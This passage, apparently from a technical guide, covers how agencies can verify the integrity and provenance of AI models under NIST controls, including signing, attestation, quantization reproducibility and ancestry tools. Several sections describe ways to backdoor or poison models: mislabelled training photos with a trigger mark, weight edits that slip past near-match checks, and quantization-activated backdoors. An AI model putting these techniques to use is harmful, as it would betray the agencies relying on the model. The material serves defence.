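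Spoczynski and Melara's performance claims are much less certain than Sentry's. They say that checking takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte and that a 100-gigabyte model takes seconds instead of minutes, but they give no measured throughput. By their own figures, the connection between main memory and the GPU carries 32 gigabytes per second, so moving 100 gigabytes takes at least three seconds before any hashing. The millisecond figure could apply only to data already in GPU memory.

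They also estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second, or one to two minutes for a 140-gigabyte model. An agency that checks a model once at startup may find this acceptable. GPU hashing is more attractive for frequent re-checks or for systems that start new servers many times a day.

### Changes between the check and the use

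A file can pass the check and then change before the server reads it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In Kliukovkin's design, the initializer leaves the verified files on a disk volume that the pod's containers share. Another container in the pod, or an administrator who can run commands inside the pod, could alter them.

In this design, the model server's container mounts the volume as read-only. This stops an intruder who takes over the server from changing the files, but it does not restrict any other container that can write to the volume. The agency can reduce the risk further by keeping unrelated containers out of the pod and limiting who can run commands in it.

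A restart can also bypass the check. If only the model server crashes, Kubernetes restarts that container without rerunning the initializer, and the server reloads whatever is on the volume. The SI-7(1) entry in the dam example calls for a check whenever the serving software loads a model, so checking only in the initializer would not satisfy it.

The most reliable fix is for the program to read the file into memory once, hash that copy, and load the model from it. Sample code in Spoczynski and Melara's paper instead reads and hashes the model file, then opens the same path again to load the weights. Someone could defeat the check by swapping the file between the two reads, although closing this gap is one of the paper's main aims.

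Periodic re-checks limit how long an altered file can go unnoticed. Kliukovkin mentions a prototype of Sigstore's operator that keeps a checking container running beside the model server. The hardware limits how often it can check. Reading a 140-gigabyte model from his test disk takes about 20 minutes, so the container could easily check daily but not every few minutes. These checks read the copy on disk, while the server uses the copy in memory.

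### Changes in memory

A Rowhammer attack can change weights in GPU memory without writing to them. The attacker's program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. The program must run on the same GPU, which is possible when several customers or projects share one.

*GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker can flip bits in model weights held in the GDDR6 memory of NVIDIA GPUs, reducing the models' accuracy by up to 80 percent. The attack does not change the files on disk, so their digests and signatures would still be valid.

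Error-correcting code (ECC) memory, the usual defense against bit flips, stores extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), three or more flips in one group can defeat ECC, and GPUs with GDDR memory often have it turned off by default. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that ECC was enough to stop the four earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, which caused only tens of flips in each memory bank. Its own attack uses a less regular access pattern to target GPUs with ECC turned on. An agency should still enable ECC, but it is safer not to share the GPU with untrusted programs.

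Re-hashing the weights in GPU memory could detect such changes. Sentry's threat model covers only tampering that happens before the weights reach the GPU, but its hashing code works on weights already there, so a system could run it again at intervals. If the serving software converts the weights or splits them across GPUs during loading, their digests no longer match the vendor's, so the system would record its own digests immediately after a verified load and compare later ones with those. An owner could specify this check as the control for SI-7(17). If a comparison fails, reloading the verified file restores the weights.

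Even this would miss some attacks. A language model also keeps temporary results in GPU memory, including the KV cache, which saves it from reprocessing earlier text. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* concerns bit flips in this cache, which can affect the model's output while every weight stays correct. The cache's contents change with each request, so there is no fixed digest to compare them with.

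Hardware attestation addresses whether the checking program can be trusted if an intruder controls the operating system. Some processors can run a virtual machine isolated from the rest of the system and produce a signed record of the software the virtual machine started with. Intel calls this Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and NVIDIA offers a similar feature on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. If the checking program runs in such an environment and adds the model's digest to the signed record, a remote system can confirm which program checked which weights.

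Spoczynski and Melara want to extend this protection from the CPU to the GPU, but they list this as a future capability that depends on new Intel hardware features. Attestation also requires the agency to trust the chip's manufacturer and its signing keys. A record made at startup describes the weights as they were then, so detecting a bit that flips later requires another measurement.

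## Provenance, custody and pedigree under SR-4

The vendor's signature can show who released a set of weights, and trusted hardware can show which weights a server loaded. SR-4, Provenance, covers the history of the weights before release. It requires an organization to "document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance" of the systems, components and associated data that it specifies. NIST defines provenance as the "chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" of a component and its data. The record may also include the people and processes involved in work on the component.

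The words "associated data" matter for AI, because they allow an owner to list the training data as well as the weights.

### Five terms

Security plans often use the following words as if they were interchangeable. The examples refer to the dam agency's crack classifier.

| Term | Question | Evidence for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Are the bytes the same as at some earlier moment? | A digest recorded at that moment |
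| Authenticity | Did the file come from the party it is supposed to come from? | The vendor's signature, checked against the identity in the contract |
| Custody | Who held the file, and when? | A log of each transfer from the vendor to the server |
| Provenance | How did the file come to exist, and what has happened to it since? | Records of training, ownership and changes, plus the custody log |
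| Pedigree | What is the file made of, and has anyone checked? | A validated list of the photographs, code and earlier models behind it |

One property can hold without the others. If an agency downloads a model from an unknown account and records its digest that day, it can later show that the file hasn't changed since, even without knowing who made the model. A courier's log can record every hour of a disk's journey even if the disk held the wrong model at the start.

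Custody is part of provenance, since NIST's definition of provenance includes ownership and location over time. NIST uses "pedigree" to mean the validation of a component's composition and provenance, so a supplier's list of what the component contains is not a pedigree until somebody has checked it.

### A control in no baseline

NIST SP 800-53B leaves SR-4 and its four enhancements out of the low, moderate and high baselines. FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* likewise leaves them out of all its classes. SR-4 therefore applies only if the system's owner or an overlay adds it. A high-impact system can meet its baseline with no record of how its model was trained. Owners of national security systems have to look up SR-4 in the CNSS instruction instead.

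Other supply chain controls apply by default. SR-3 is in all three baselines and has a blank where the organization lists its supply chain controls, so an owner could require provenance there without selecting SR-4. FedRAMP's guidance on SR-3 already requires cloud providers to document custody, but it refers to devices, so a provider could reasonably argue that it doesn't cover model files.

An owner who adds SR-4 should be specific when filling in the blank for the systems, components and data it covers. If the dam agency writes only "the crack classifier", an assessor might accept a purchase order and a download date. Writing "the classifier's release directory, and the photographs and labels used to train and test it" would require the vendor to supply much more. NIST also advises organizations to prevent and monitor unauthorized changes to provenance records, so those records belong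 on the SI-7 list of protected files.

### What a signature contributes to each enhancement

SR-4(1), Identity, requires unique identification of the organizations, tools, processes and people in the supply chain of a system and its critical components. A model signature identifies only the signer, and a shared address such as release@damvendor.example does not show which employee signed. The agency still needs to know who took and labeled the photographs, which cloud company ran the training, and whether a contractor compressed the result. According to NIST, identification should be good enough to support an investigation, for example after another company buys a supplier. If a labeling firm discovers that an intruder has been changing its labels, the agency has to find out whether its classifier was trained on the altered ones.

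SR-4(2), Track and Trace, covers following a component through the supply chain by a unique identifier. NIST's examples are serial numbers and radio-frequency tags. Unlike these, a digest cannot be moved to a different model. But every copy of the model has the same digest, so a digest cannot distinguish the copy on the server from one on a lost laptop. Distinguishing copies takes a custody log that records each copy's holder, location and dates, with a fresh digest at every handover. If a copy's digest matched when the vendor's courier delivered it on Monday but not when an administrator loaded it into a storage bucket on Thursday, investigators know which three days to examine. The log for a disk carried to an isolated network may already exist, because MP-5 (Media Transport) requires organizations to document the transport of storage media outside controlled areas for moderate- and high-impact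 systems.

OMS fits SR-4(3), Validate as Genuine and Not Altered, better than it fits any other enhancement. NIST lists hash verification and digital signatures among the ways to do this. The owner could fill in the enhancement's blank with "Verify the vendor's OMS signature against the identity named in the contract before first use." A successful check covers both "genuine" and "not altered", but only from the moment of signing. NIST also suggests watching for performance outside specifications. When the classifier arrives, the agency could run it on the agency's own photographs and compare the score with the vendor's figure. This would catch a crude substitute but probably not a backdoor.

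SR-4(4), Supply Chain Integrity — Pedigree, has two blanks for the organization to fill in, one for controls and one for the analysis that validates the composition and provenance of critical or mission-essential products. For software, composition means the open-source and proprietary code in a product and the version of each part. An analyst can often identify the libraries in a finished program by examining it, but can't identify the classifier's training photographs this way because training blends the influence of every photograph into the same 86 million numbers. The classifier's composition has to be documented from records made during training, which a bill of materials for AI can organize. An OMS manifest lists the files in the package but not what was used to produce the weights.

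Any of these enhancements brings the base control with it, so an agency cannot adopt the signature check in SR-4(3) and skip the documentation.

#### SR-11 and counterfeit models

SR-11, Component Authenticity, is in all three baselines and in FedRAMP's Classes B, C and D. It requires organizations to have an anti-counterfeit policy that includes ways to detect counterfeit components and keep them out, and to report counterfeits to recipients they choose, which NIST says can include CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A copy of the dam classifier from a look-alike account called `damvendor-ai` would be a counterfeit in the ordinary sense, and checking the signer's identity would expose it.

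Because SI-7 is not in the low baseline, SR-11 may be the only default control that gives an agency a reason to check model signatures on a low-impact system. This reading is open to challenge because two neighboring enhancements deal with repairs and with scanning for counterfeits, and an assessor used to fake network equipment may not expect the policy to cover model files. SR-11(1) supports the reading, since it requires training staff to detect counterfeit components and explicitly includes software. Even with signatures, the agency has to write the policy, the training and the reporting procedure.

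### Attestations for a training run

The records that SR-4(1) and SR-4(4) need can take the same form as a model signature. An in-toto statement, the format inside `model.sig`, can hold any claim about a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, defines a claim for *build provenance*, meaning how a file was produced. Software vendors use it for compiled programs, and *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) notes that it is starting to see some use for fine-tuning.

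For the dam classifier, a shortened SLSA statement might look like this:

```
{
  "_type": ".../Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "crack-classifier-3", "digest": { "sha256": "<R>" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": ".../provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": { "config": "train.yaml", "seed": 7 },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "dam-photos", "digest": { "sha256": "<D>" } },
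        { "name": "training-code", "digest": { "gitCommit": "<C>" } },
        { "name": "training-image", "digest": { "sha256": "<E>" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": { "builder": { "id": ".../training-platform" } }
  }
}
```

The subject is the same root digest *R* that appears in the model's OMS signature, so the two statements are linked even if the vendor publishes them months apart. This works only if the training platform and the signer compute *R* the same way. If they ignore different files, or only one of them hashes large files in pieces, they get different values of *R* for the same model. Matching *R* does not replace the full OMS check, which also compares file names.

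SLSA grades the platform that writes the provenance statement. At Build Level 1, the provenance only has to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted platform that generates and signs it. At Level 3, the platform must also isolate runs from one another and keep the signing key away from user-controlled steps, so that a training script cannot write its own provenance. Even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list every input, so a dataset could be missing.

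### One chain, from photographs to test score

The dam vendor's training run has five links that an agency could check:

| Link | What the record contains | A problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Digest *D* of the list of photographs and labels | The vendor used a set it had already withdrawn |
| Training code | Git commit *C*, the settings and the random seed | The run used a branch that nobody had reviewed |
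| Environment | Digest *E* of the container image, with the GPU type and driver | A library in the image had a known flaw |
| Output weights | Root digest *R* | The released model is not the one this run produced |
| Evaluation | *R*, the digest of the test photographs, and the score | The vendor tested an earlier version |

The agency computes *R* from the files it received and finds the provenance statement whose subject is *R*. It compares *D*, *C* and *E* in that statement with values it has approved or that the vendor's contract specifies. The evaluation is a separate statement about *R*, perhaps signed by a test laboratory. If the vendor's test report refers to the root digest of version 2 and the agency has version 3, the score does not apply to the agency's model.

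The chain often breaks between training and release. Training usually ends with a checkpoint (a saved state of the model), which the vendor converts to a release format and packages with the label list. If the platform hashed the checkpoint, that digest will not match *R*, and the vendor needs another attestation with the checkpoint as input and the release as output. Git commit IDs are another common weakness because most repositories still compute them with SHA-1, so a careful vendor also records a SHA-256 digest of the source code.

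How far *D* can be trusted depends on who computed it. If an engineer typed it into a settings file, it describes the dataset the engineer meant to use, which may not be the one the program read. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents an open-source training platform designed to address this problem. As a neutral observer, the platform records the datasets, base model, settings, container image and outputs during training and links their digests in a signed in-toto attestation, so the user does not have to rely on the model provider's own report.

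### Atlas

*Atlas*, from Intel Labs, covers every stage from data preparation to deployment. Two of its designers also proposed the SYCL design for hashing on GPUs. It describes OMS as a crucial building block but not enough to track a model's full lineage. It also notes that common experiment-tracking tools usually keep unauthenticated records, so a vendor's existing training logs are poor evidence.

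The design has four parts:

1. A program called the attestation client hashes every file that enters or leaves a step.
2. The step runs inside a trusted execution environment, such as an Intel TDX virtual machine. When it ends, the client signs a record of the inputs, outputs, software and operations with a key that the hardware generated.
3. The record includes the hash of the record for each verified input, so the records form a chain back to the data.
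4. A transparency log stores the records, along with the known good digests of files and system components.

A verifier checks the signatures and digests, then checks whether each step ran as expected, and then the chain as far back as its policy requires. The prototype runs on Kubeflow, a system for machine-learning workflows, and uses Intel TDX and a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor log.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning two small language models, BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Training took less than 8 percent longer, and caching cut verification time by up to half. They call these results preliminary. They base their security analysis on the design and report no attempted attacks, so the overhead figure is better supported than the security claims.

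If the hardware and its keys are sound, an Atlas record can show that a particular program read files with particular digests and wrote weights with another. It can also expose a skipped step or a swapped file. But if the vendor's photographs were poisoned before they reached the pipeline, the client would hash them without detecting the problem. The design also assumes that the transparency service's operator is trustworthy, and it does not cover physical or side-channel attacks on the hardware. Support for GPUs, which do most of the computation in training large models, was incomplete when the paper appeared.

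### An Internet-Draft that extends to the model's answers

Some agencies use a model hosted by the vendor and never hold the weights. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain that continues to each answer. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, and is not itself a standard. The March 2026 version expired on 2 October 2026, and the IETF tells readers to cite drafts only as work in progress.

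The chain has signed records for the training data, the weights, an optional compressed version, the deployment and each output. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. The provider hashes every training document and combines the digests in a Merkle tree, so it can prove that one document was in the corpus without revealing the others. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, the tree has about 24 levels, so a proof needs about 24 digests, or 768 bytes.

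This kind of proof shows only that an item is in the corpus, not that the training program read the corpus. An agency that learns of a poisoned web page would rather have proof that the page was *not* in the corpus, and the draft has no procedure for that.

Some fields are plain statements by the issuer. The data record has an entry for whether all the data is licensed and another for how many documents a poison screening flagged. In the example, the number flagged is zero, which could mean that the data is clean or that the screening method is weak, and there is no way to tell which from the signature.

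The weight record also has no fields for the training code, the software environment or an evaluation, so it would cover only two of the five links in the dam example. Its hash covers the tensors but not the tokenizer, configuration or chat template. The hash will not match an OMS root digest, so the vendor would need another statement to connect the two.

The signed answers are the most original part of the scheme. Each signature covers the answer's hash, the request's hash, the model's name and the weight hash, so an agency could later prove what a provider sent in reply to a given request. The signature would not by itself stop a provider from running a cheaper model and signing the expensive model's weight hash. The deployment record has a field for hardware attestation, which could address this if the hardware measured the weights and kept the signing key inside. Sharif reports no implementation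 or test of the scheme.

### A signed model with undisclosed training data

The dam vendor could sign its release properly but treat its training photographs as a trade secret. Many publishers of open-weight language models put customers in a similar position by releasing weights without the training data.

The agency can still verify the signature as SR-4(3) describes, keep a custody log from the day of release, and record the vendor as the origin. It cannot document how the vendor developed the model, and it has almost nothing to validate for SR-4(4). Whether it meets the base control depends on which systems, components and data it listed in the control's assignment. If the list includes training data, the agency would not meet the control and would have to change the vendor, the list or the authorizing official's view of the risk. Quietly shortening the list to match what the vendor will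 disclose would make the plan compliant without reducing the risk.

Instead of disclosing the photographs, the vendor could give the agency *D*, the digest of the dataset. The digest reveals nothing useful about the photographs' content, but it commits the vendor to one set. If the classifier later misses cracks in a suspicious pattern, an auditor under a confidentiality agreement can inspect the vendor's files and check that they match *D*. Without *D*, the vendor could show the auditor a cleaner set.

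### A complete record from a dishonest builder

Now suppose the vendor supplies everything. The SLSA statement lists the photographs, code, container image and output, every signature is valid, and the log is complete. But an engineer who controlled the training platform added 300 photographs in which a crack next to a yellow survey mark is labeled "no crack", trained on the enlarged set, and then wrote the digest of the original set into the statement.

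Every check passes. The agency can recompute *D* from the original photographs and *R* from the weights, but no quick calculation shows that *R* came from *D*. The only evidence for that link is the signer's statement.

A signed provenance record is a claim by its signer. The signature identifies the signer and makes later changes to the record detectable, so if the claim proves false, the agency can show exactly what the vendor claimed and when. The signature does not show that the vendor was honest or well informed. An honest vendor can sign a false record by mistake, for example if a script reads last month's folder.

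A separate platform, such as AIBoMGen's or one at SLSA Build Level 3, shifts trust from the engineer to the platform's operator. This helps against one rogue employee but changes little if the vendor as a whole is dishonest and runs the platform.

### Trusted hardware and re-execution

Trusted hardware makes the testimony stronger when all of these hold:

- The measured program hashes the photographs as it reads them for training. If it hashes one folder and trains on another, the hardware will certify the wrong link.
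- Somebody the agency trusts has read that program. The hardware shows which code ran, not whether the code is honest.
- The protected environment includes the GPUs, or the program can detect changes to the results they return.
- The agency accepts the chip manufacturer's keys and the remaining risk of physical attacks.

Under these conditions the engineer can no longer substitute the old digest, because the record would contain the digest of the enlarged set, which would not match the one the agency approved. If the engineer added the 300 photographs before the approval, the digests would match, and only inspecting the photographs could reveal the addition. The performance overhead may be tolerable. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a separate study in which Intel's trusted environments slowed large language models such as Llama 2 by less than 10 percent.

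Independent re-execution relies on repeating the training instead of on hardware. Another party trains the model again with the same photographs, code and environment, then compares the result with *R*. An exact match would be strong evidence but is hard to get, because computers round after each addition and GPUs may add numbers in a different order on each run. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Over millions of steps, such differences change the weights and therefore every digest. The vendor can often force a fixed order if it plans for this before training, though training is then somewhat slower. Otherwise the second party can only compare how the two models behave, which could easily miss a backdoor unless the test photographs happen to include a yellow mark.

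A dam agency can afford to retrain a 344-megabyte classifier if the vendor will share the training photographs with a laboratory. Retraining a 70-billion-weight language model would cost far more than most agencies could justify. The steps after training are much cheaper to repeat. The agency can convert the vendor's checkpoint to the release format and compare digests, and rerun the evaluation on both the vendor's test photographs and its own.

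## Quantized and fine-tuned copies of a signed model

Vendors sign the files they release, but many users run converted copies. Conversion may change the file format, store each weight in fewer bits (quantization) or train the model further on new data (fine-tuning). All three change the files' bytes, so the vendor's OMS signature no longer matches, even if the conversion is correct. An agency that receives such a copy needs another way to connect it to the model the vendor signed.

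### When two files are the same model

People use "the same model" for at least four relationships:

| Relationship | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | Two downloads of one release | Compare digests |
| Identical numbers | The same weights saved in another file format | Load both files and compare the numbers |
| Faithful conversion | A 4-bit file made from the signed weights by a stated method | Repeat the conversion, or obtain evidence of how it ran |
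| Common ancestry | A model and a fine-tuned version of it | Training records, or a statistical comparison of the weights |

A digest or signature is valid only for a byte-identical copy of the model. Two servers running identical weights may still give different answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that a model's results can change with the system configuration, such as the type of GPU or the number of requests it processes at once. Comparing a few answers is therefore a poor substitute for comparing digests.

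Cisco's *Model Provenance Constitution* defines two models as related if one derives from the other's weights. This includes exact copies, fine-tuned versions, quantized versions and merges of several models, but not models that different teams trained from scratch with the same architecture. The definition suits licensing disputes and the tracing of inherited flaws, but an integrity check needs a much narrower one.

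### How quantization works

Publishers usually release language models at 16 bits per weight. Quantization often reduces this to 4 so the model fits on a smaller machine. GGUF, a popular file format for the result, comes from llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers.

With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. To make the most of them, llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block, plus a whole number (a code) for each weight. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. In a simplified block of four weights with a scale of 0.04, the conversion looks like this:

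| Original weight | Code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 3 | 0.12 |
| −0.32 | −8 | −0.32 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.28 | 7 | 0.28 |

The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. The person converting the model can supply an importance matrix, or imatrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text. The search then gives more weight to errors that are likely to matter. They can also keep some tensors at higher precision. The final bytes therefore depend on the source weights, the precision chosen for each tensor, any imatrix used and the conversion program.

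### Why the same conversion can produce different bytes

Computers normally round after every arithmetic operation. Many processors can also combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds only once, which is called floating-point contraction. The compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program) determines whether a program uses it.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product, 5.6088, to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Real computers keep many more digits, but when two candidate scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference may decide which one the search picks. A new scale changes the stored bytes and can change the codes in its block.

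Liu and Tsai quantized one 1.5-billion-weight model in four formats on an Apple computer and an x86 Linux machine. Repeating a conversion on the same machine always gave the same bytes, but three of the four formats differed between machines. The fourth, an 8-bit format called Q8_0 that does not use the scale search, matched. By default, only the Apple build combined floating-point operations, which is called contraction. Turning contraction off with the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off` made all four formats match. An open-source developer had already reported this effect and proposed the option to the llama.cpp project, which had not adopted it as of September 2026.

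The option seems to have almost no effect on quality. On a standard text, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 10.750 with the option and 10.744 without it. The difference is within the margin of error, but the test covered only one model in one format.

Reproducible builds of ordinary software have a similar problem, but many of the differences there are timestamps and folder names, which tools can strip out. Here the differences are in the weights themselves, so tools can't remove them.

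### Rebuilding published files

Liu and Tsai also checked whether an outsider could rebuild the compressed models that people actually download. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that had no weight files. For one file in each of the other 198, they looked for four things:

- the full-precision source weights
- the version of the conversion program
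- the imatrix, if the publisher used one
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings

None of the 198 had enough information disclosed to pass. The source weights and any imatrix were available for up to 148 of them. The llama.cpp release was listed on 19 model cards, but no card listed the compiler, processor type or contraction setting.

The zero partly reflects the GGUF format, which has no field for the build environment, so a publisher could pass only by describing it somewhere else. An outsider can still rebuild some files by guessing the environment and checking whether the digest matches. Liu and Tsai did this for at least three of the 198 files but did not try it across the whole sample.

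They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models with 0.8 to 7 billion weights. The same publisher had converted all four models and listed the llama.cpp release in its model cards. Using only that release, its default settings and the published imatrix, they reproduced one of the eight files.

The two other settings that mattered most were the precision of each tensor and floating-point contraction. The publisher had kept some tensors in a 4-bit file at higher precision, which the file's "Q4_K_M" label does not show. The model card does not mention these choices either, but the file's header lists them, so an outsider can copy them. With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86, and five matched on an Arm machine.

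The remaining mismatches had different causes:

- The 4-bit version of the 7-billion-weight model matched on neither machine. The publisher had used an older llama.cpp release that adapts its code to the processor it is built on, and none of the six configurations they tried gave the right bytes.
- Two 8-bit files matched on x86 but not on Arm. In each, one tensor contained blocks of zeros that the two processors stored as different codes. The restored numbers were identical, so a strict digest comparison would reject a file that is numerically correct.

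They also tried to recompute one model's imatrix from the same sample text. None of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005 percent, but it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Anyone who wants others to rebuild a file must therefore publish the exact imatrix and its digest.

The rate of seven out of eight is probably higher than it would be for most published files, because Liu and Tsai chose repositories that disclose more than most. They tested only llama.cpp's conversion on CPUs. Other common methods run on GPUs, where results may be harder to reproduce.

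### What a converter's signature shows

When an agency downloads a 4-bit language model from an account that specializes in conversions, it can tell from a valid signature who released the file, but not whether the account started from the vendor's weights or made changes beyond the conversion. The converter could sign a statement that lists the digest of the vendor's weights as an input, but like any provenance record, that is only the signer's claim. If the vendor did the conversion itself, the problem mostly disappears, because the agency already has to trust the vendor for the original model.

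A verifier who repeats the conversion and accepts a nearly identical file can miss tampering. Liu and Tsai tested this check on a 4-bit version of the 1.5-billion-weight model. Changing the build environment altered about 0.22 percent of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Random tampering usually looked different, but about two million small edits could still pass as normal variation.

Deliberate edits were harder to catch. Slightly changing the numbers for a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the change stayed under every detection threshold. This kind of edit also worked on a second prompt but failed on a third. This is fairly strong evidence against accepting near matches, because a real attacker would choose the edits carefully.

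### Three ways to verify a conversion

#### Rebuild the file and compare digests

Liu and Tsai recommend that the converter sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion, including the digest of the source weights, the precision of each tensor, the imatrix, the build environment, the tokenizer, and the chat template. Independent parties then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log, which users can check instead of rebuilding the file themselves. If all honest rebuilds give the same bytes, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file.

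Checking only a random sample of the file takes less computation but can miss small changes. If the file has *N* blocks, an attacker altered *m* of them and the checker rebuilds *k*, the chance of finding an altered block is at least 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*). A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million of the 256-weight blocks that llama.cpp uses. If an attacker altered 100 of them, a 95 percent chance of detection takes about 810,000 rebuilt blocks, or 3 percent of the file. If the attacker altered only one, the same chance of detection requires rebuilding 95 percent of the file.

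Rebuilding also can't show whether the converter chose the imatrix to favor a particular behavior, because the manifest records only which imatrix was used and the rebuilt file would match either way. GGUF converters usually start from their own 16-bit GGUF copy of the model, while the vendor signed the original files, so the check must also link that copy to the originals. Liu and Tsai showed this is possible by rebuilding the 16-bit copy of one model exactly, but they did not test it more widely.

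#### Attest the conversion in trusted hardware

If a method cannot produce the same bytes each time, the converter can run it in a trusted execution environment. The agency then does not need to rebuild the copy, but it has to trust the hardware, as with an attested training run, and someone has to review the conversion program beforehand. Liu and Tsai treat this as a fallback and did not build or test it.

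#### Convert in-house and sign the result

An agency that has the vendor's signed full-precision weights can do the conversion itself:

1. Verify the vendor's signature on the original release.
2. Convert the model with a fixed version of the program, built with contraction off.
3. Have a second person repeat the conversion on another machine, and compare the digests.
4. Test the converted model, because the vendor's scores apply to the original.
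5. Sign the new files, and record the digests of the source weights and the imatrix next to the new root digest.

For most agencies this is probably the best choice, since it does not depend on outside converters changing their habits. It requires a vendor that signs its full-precision weights, and few vendors sign anything. The agency also becomes responsible for the conversion program, which belongs on the SI-7 list alongside the model because anyone who can alter that program can alter every model it converts. If the second person uses the same altered copy, step 3 will not detect the change, so they should build the program separately from reviewed source code.

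### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning is harder to verify than quantization because training runs are hard to repeat exactly. The agency therefore usually has to rely on signed records of the parent model, the training data and the settings.

An agency can fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small separate file of adjustments that the serving software applies to the original weights. LoRA is the best-known kind. The base files do not change, so the vendor's signature on them still verifies, and the agency signs only the adapter. Merging the adapter into the weights changes them, so the vendor's signature does not verify on the merged model.

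An adapter can change a model's behavior considerably, so the agency should approve each combination of base model and adapter. Otherwise an attacker could combine a base model and an adapter that were only approved separately, just as an attacker could combine files that a publisher signs separately.

### Source weights that hide harmful behavior

None of the three methods helps if someone prepared the source weights so that harmful behavior appears only after quantization. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such an attack on GGUF formats. The full-precision model appears normal in testing, and a correct conversion brings out the harmful behavior. A rebuild still matches the quantized copy, trusted hardware records a correct run, and an agency that converts the model in-house produces the harmful version itself.

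Liu and Tsai say their protocol cannot detect this attack. They tried the published code on a small model and did not get a working attack, but they describe the run as preliminary, so it is weak evidence about how hard the attack is. Showing that the conversion was faithful does not show that the source weights are clean. An agency should at least run its safety tests on the exact compressed file it plans to deploy, although a test can easily miss behavior that needs a particular trigger.

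### Tools that estimate a model's ancestry

Many published models have no reliable record of their origin. Hugging Face has an optional, unverified field for a model's parent, and more than 60 percent of models on the site document no parent, according to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) in *modelDNA*. Several research groups have built tools that estimate ancestry from the model itself. These tools can work because fine-tuning usually makes only limited changes to the parent, as *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

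In April 2026, Cisco released one such tool, the open-source Model Provenance Kit. It first compares the configurations of two models and reports the models as related if these match closely enough. Otherwise it compares their weights in five ways, one of them based on the geometric relationships between the numbers that represent different words, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. It can also compare one model with a database of about 150 known base models.

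Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted a score above 0.70 as a match. It classified 107 pairs correctly. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives the detailed figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (pairs classified correctly) | 96.4% |
| Precision (reported matches that were real) | 98.1% |
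| Recall (related pairs that the kit found) | 94.6% |

Cisco blames all four errors on extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. That explanation does not quite fit the figures, because a precision below 100 percent means the kit also matched at least one unrelated pair. The reported accuracy may also be too high. According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the developers set the weighting of the five comparisons using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one used to measure accuracy. A fair test would use pairs that were not used for tuning.

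The kit is meant to recognize a model after someone has changed it, so even a perfect score on this benchmark would not make it an integrity check. Cisco reports that the kit found every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy. A copy that an attacker fine-tuned to add a backdoor should therefore also score high, whereas a digest comparison would reject it.

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Cisco and the company VAIL, calls a fingerprint (a set of measurements that tends to persist through later training) a "detection signal" and does not treat its score as a probability or as proof. The study examined NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen weights. On average, 20.9 percent of the 15 closest matches to each Qwen-based Nemotron model were Qwen models, compared with 12.0 percent of the whole catalog. VAIL's method,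 which measures behavior instead of weights, found a similar pattern. The ancestry was detectable across the group, but most of the closest matches to a Qwen-based model were not Qwen models.

Other tools have similar limits. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that models favor internally when given fixed prompts. A 4-bit copy scored 0.82 to 0.85 for similarity to its original, but two different models scored as high as 0.81, leaving almost no margin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier method failed after certain transformations of the weights, so someone may be able to hide a model's origin by altering them.

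These tools are still useful as supporting evidence for SR-4. An agency could use one to question a vendor's claim that it trained a model from scratch, or to find which of its own models may descend from one with a newly discovered flaw. It should check the weight-based score, which Cisco's kit reports as the "identity score", as well as the verdict, because the kit can report a "Confirmed Match" from the configuration alone. An attacker could therefore get that verdict by pairing different weights with a copied configuration file.

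## Pinned dataset snapshots and web data that changes

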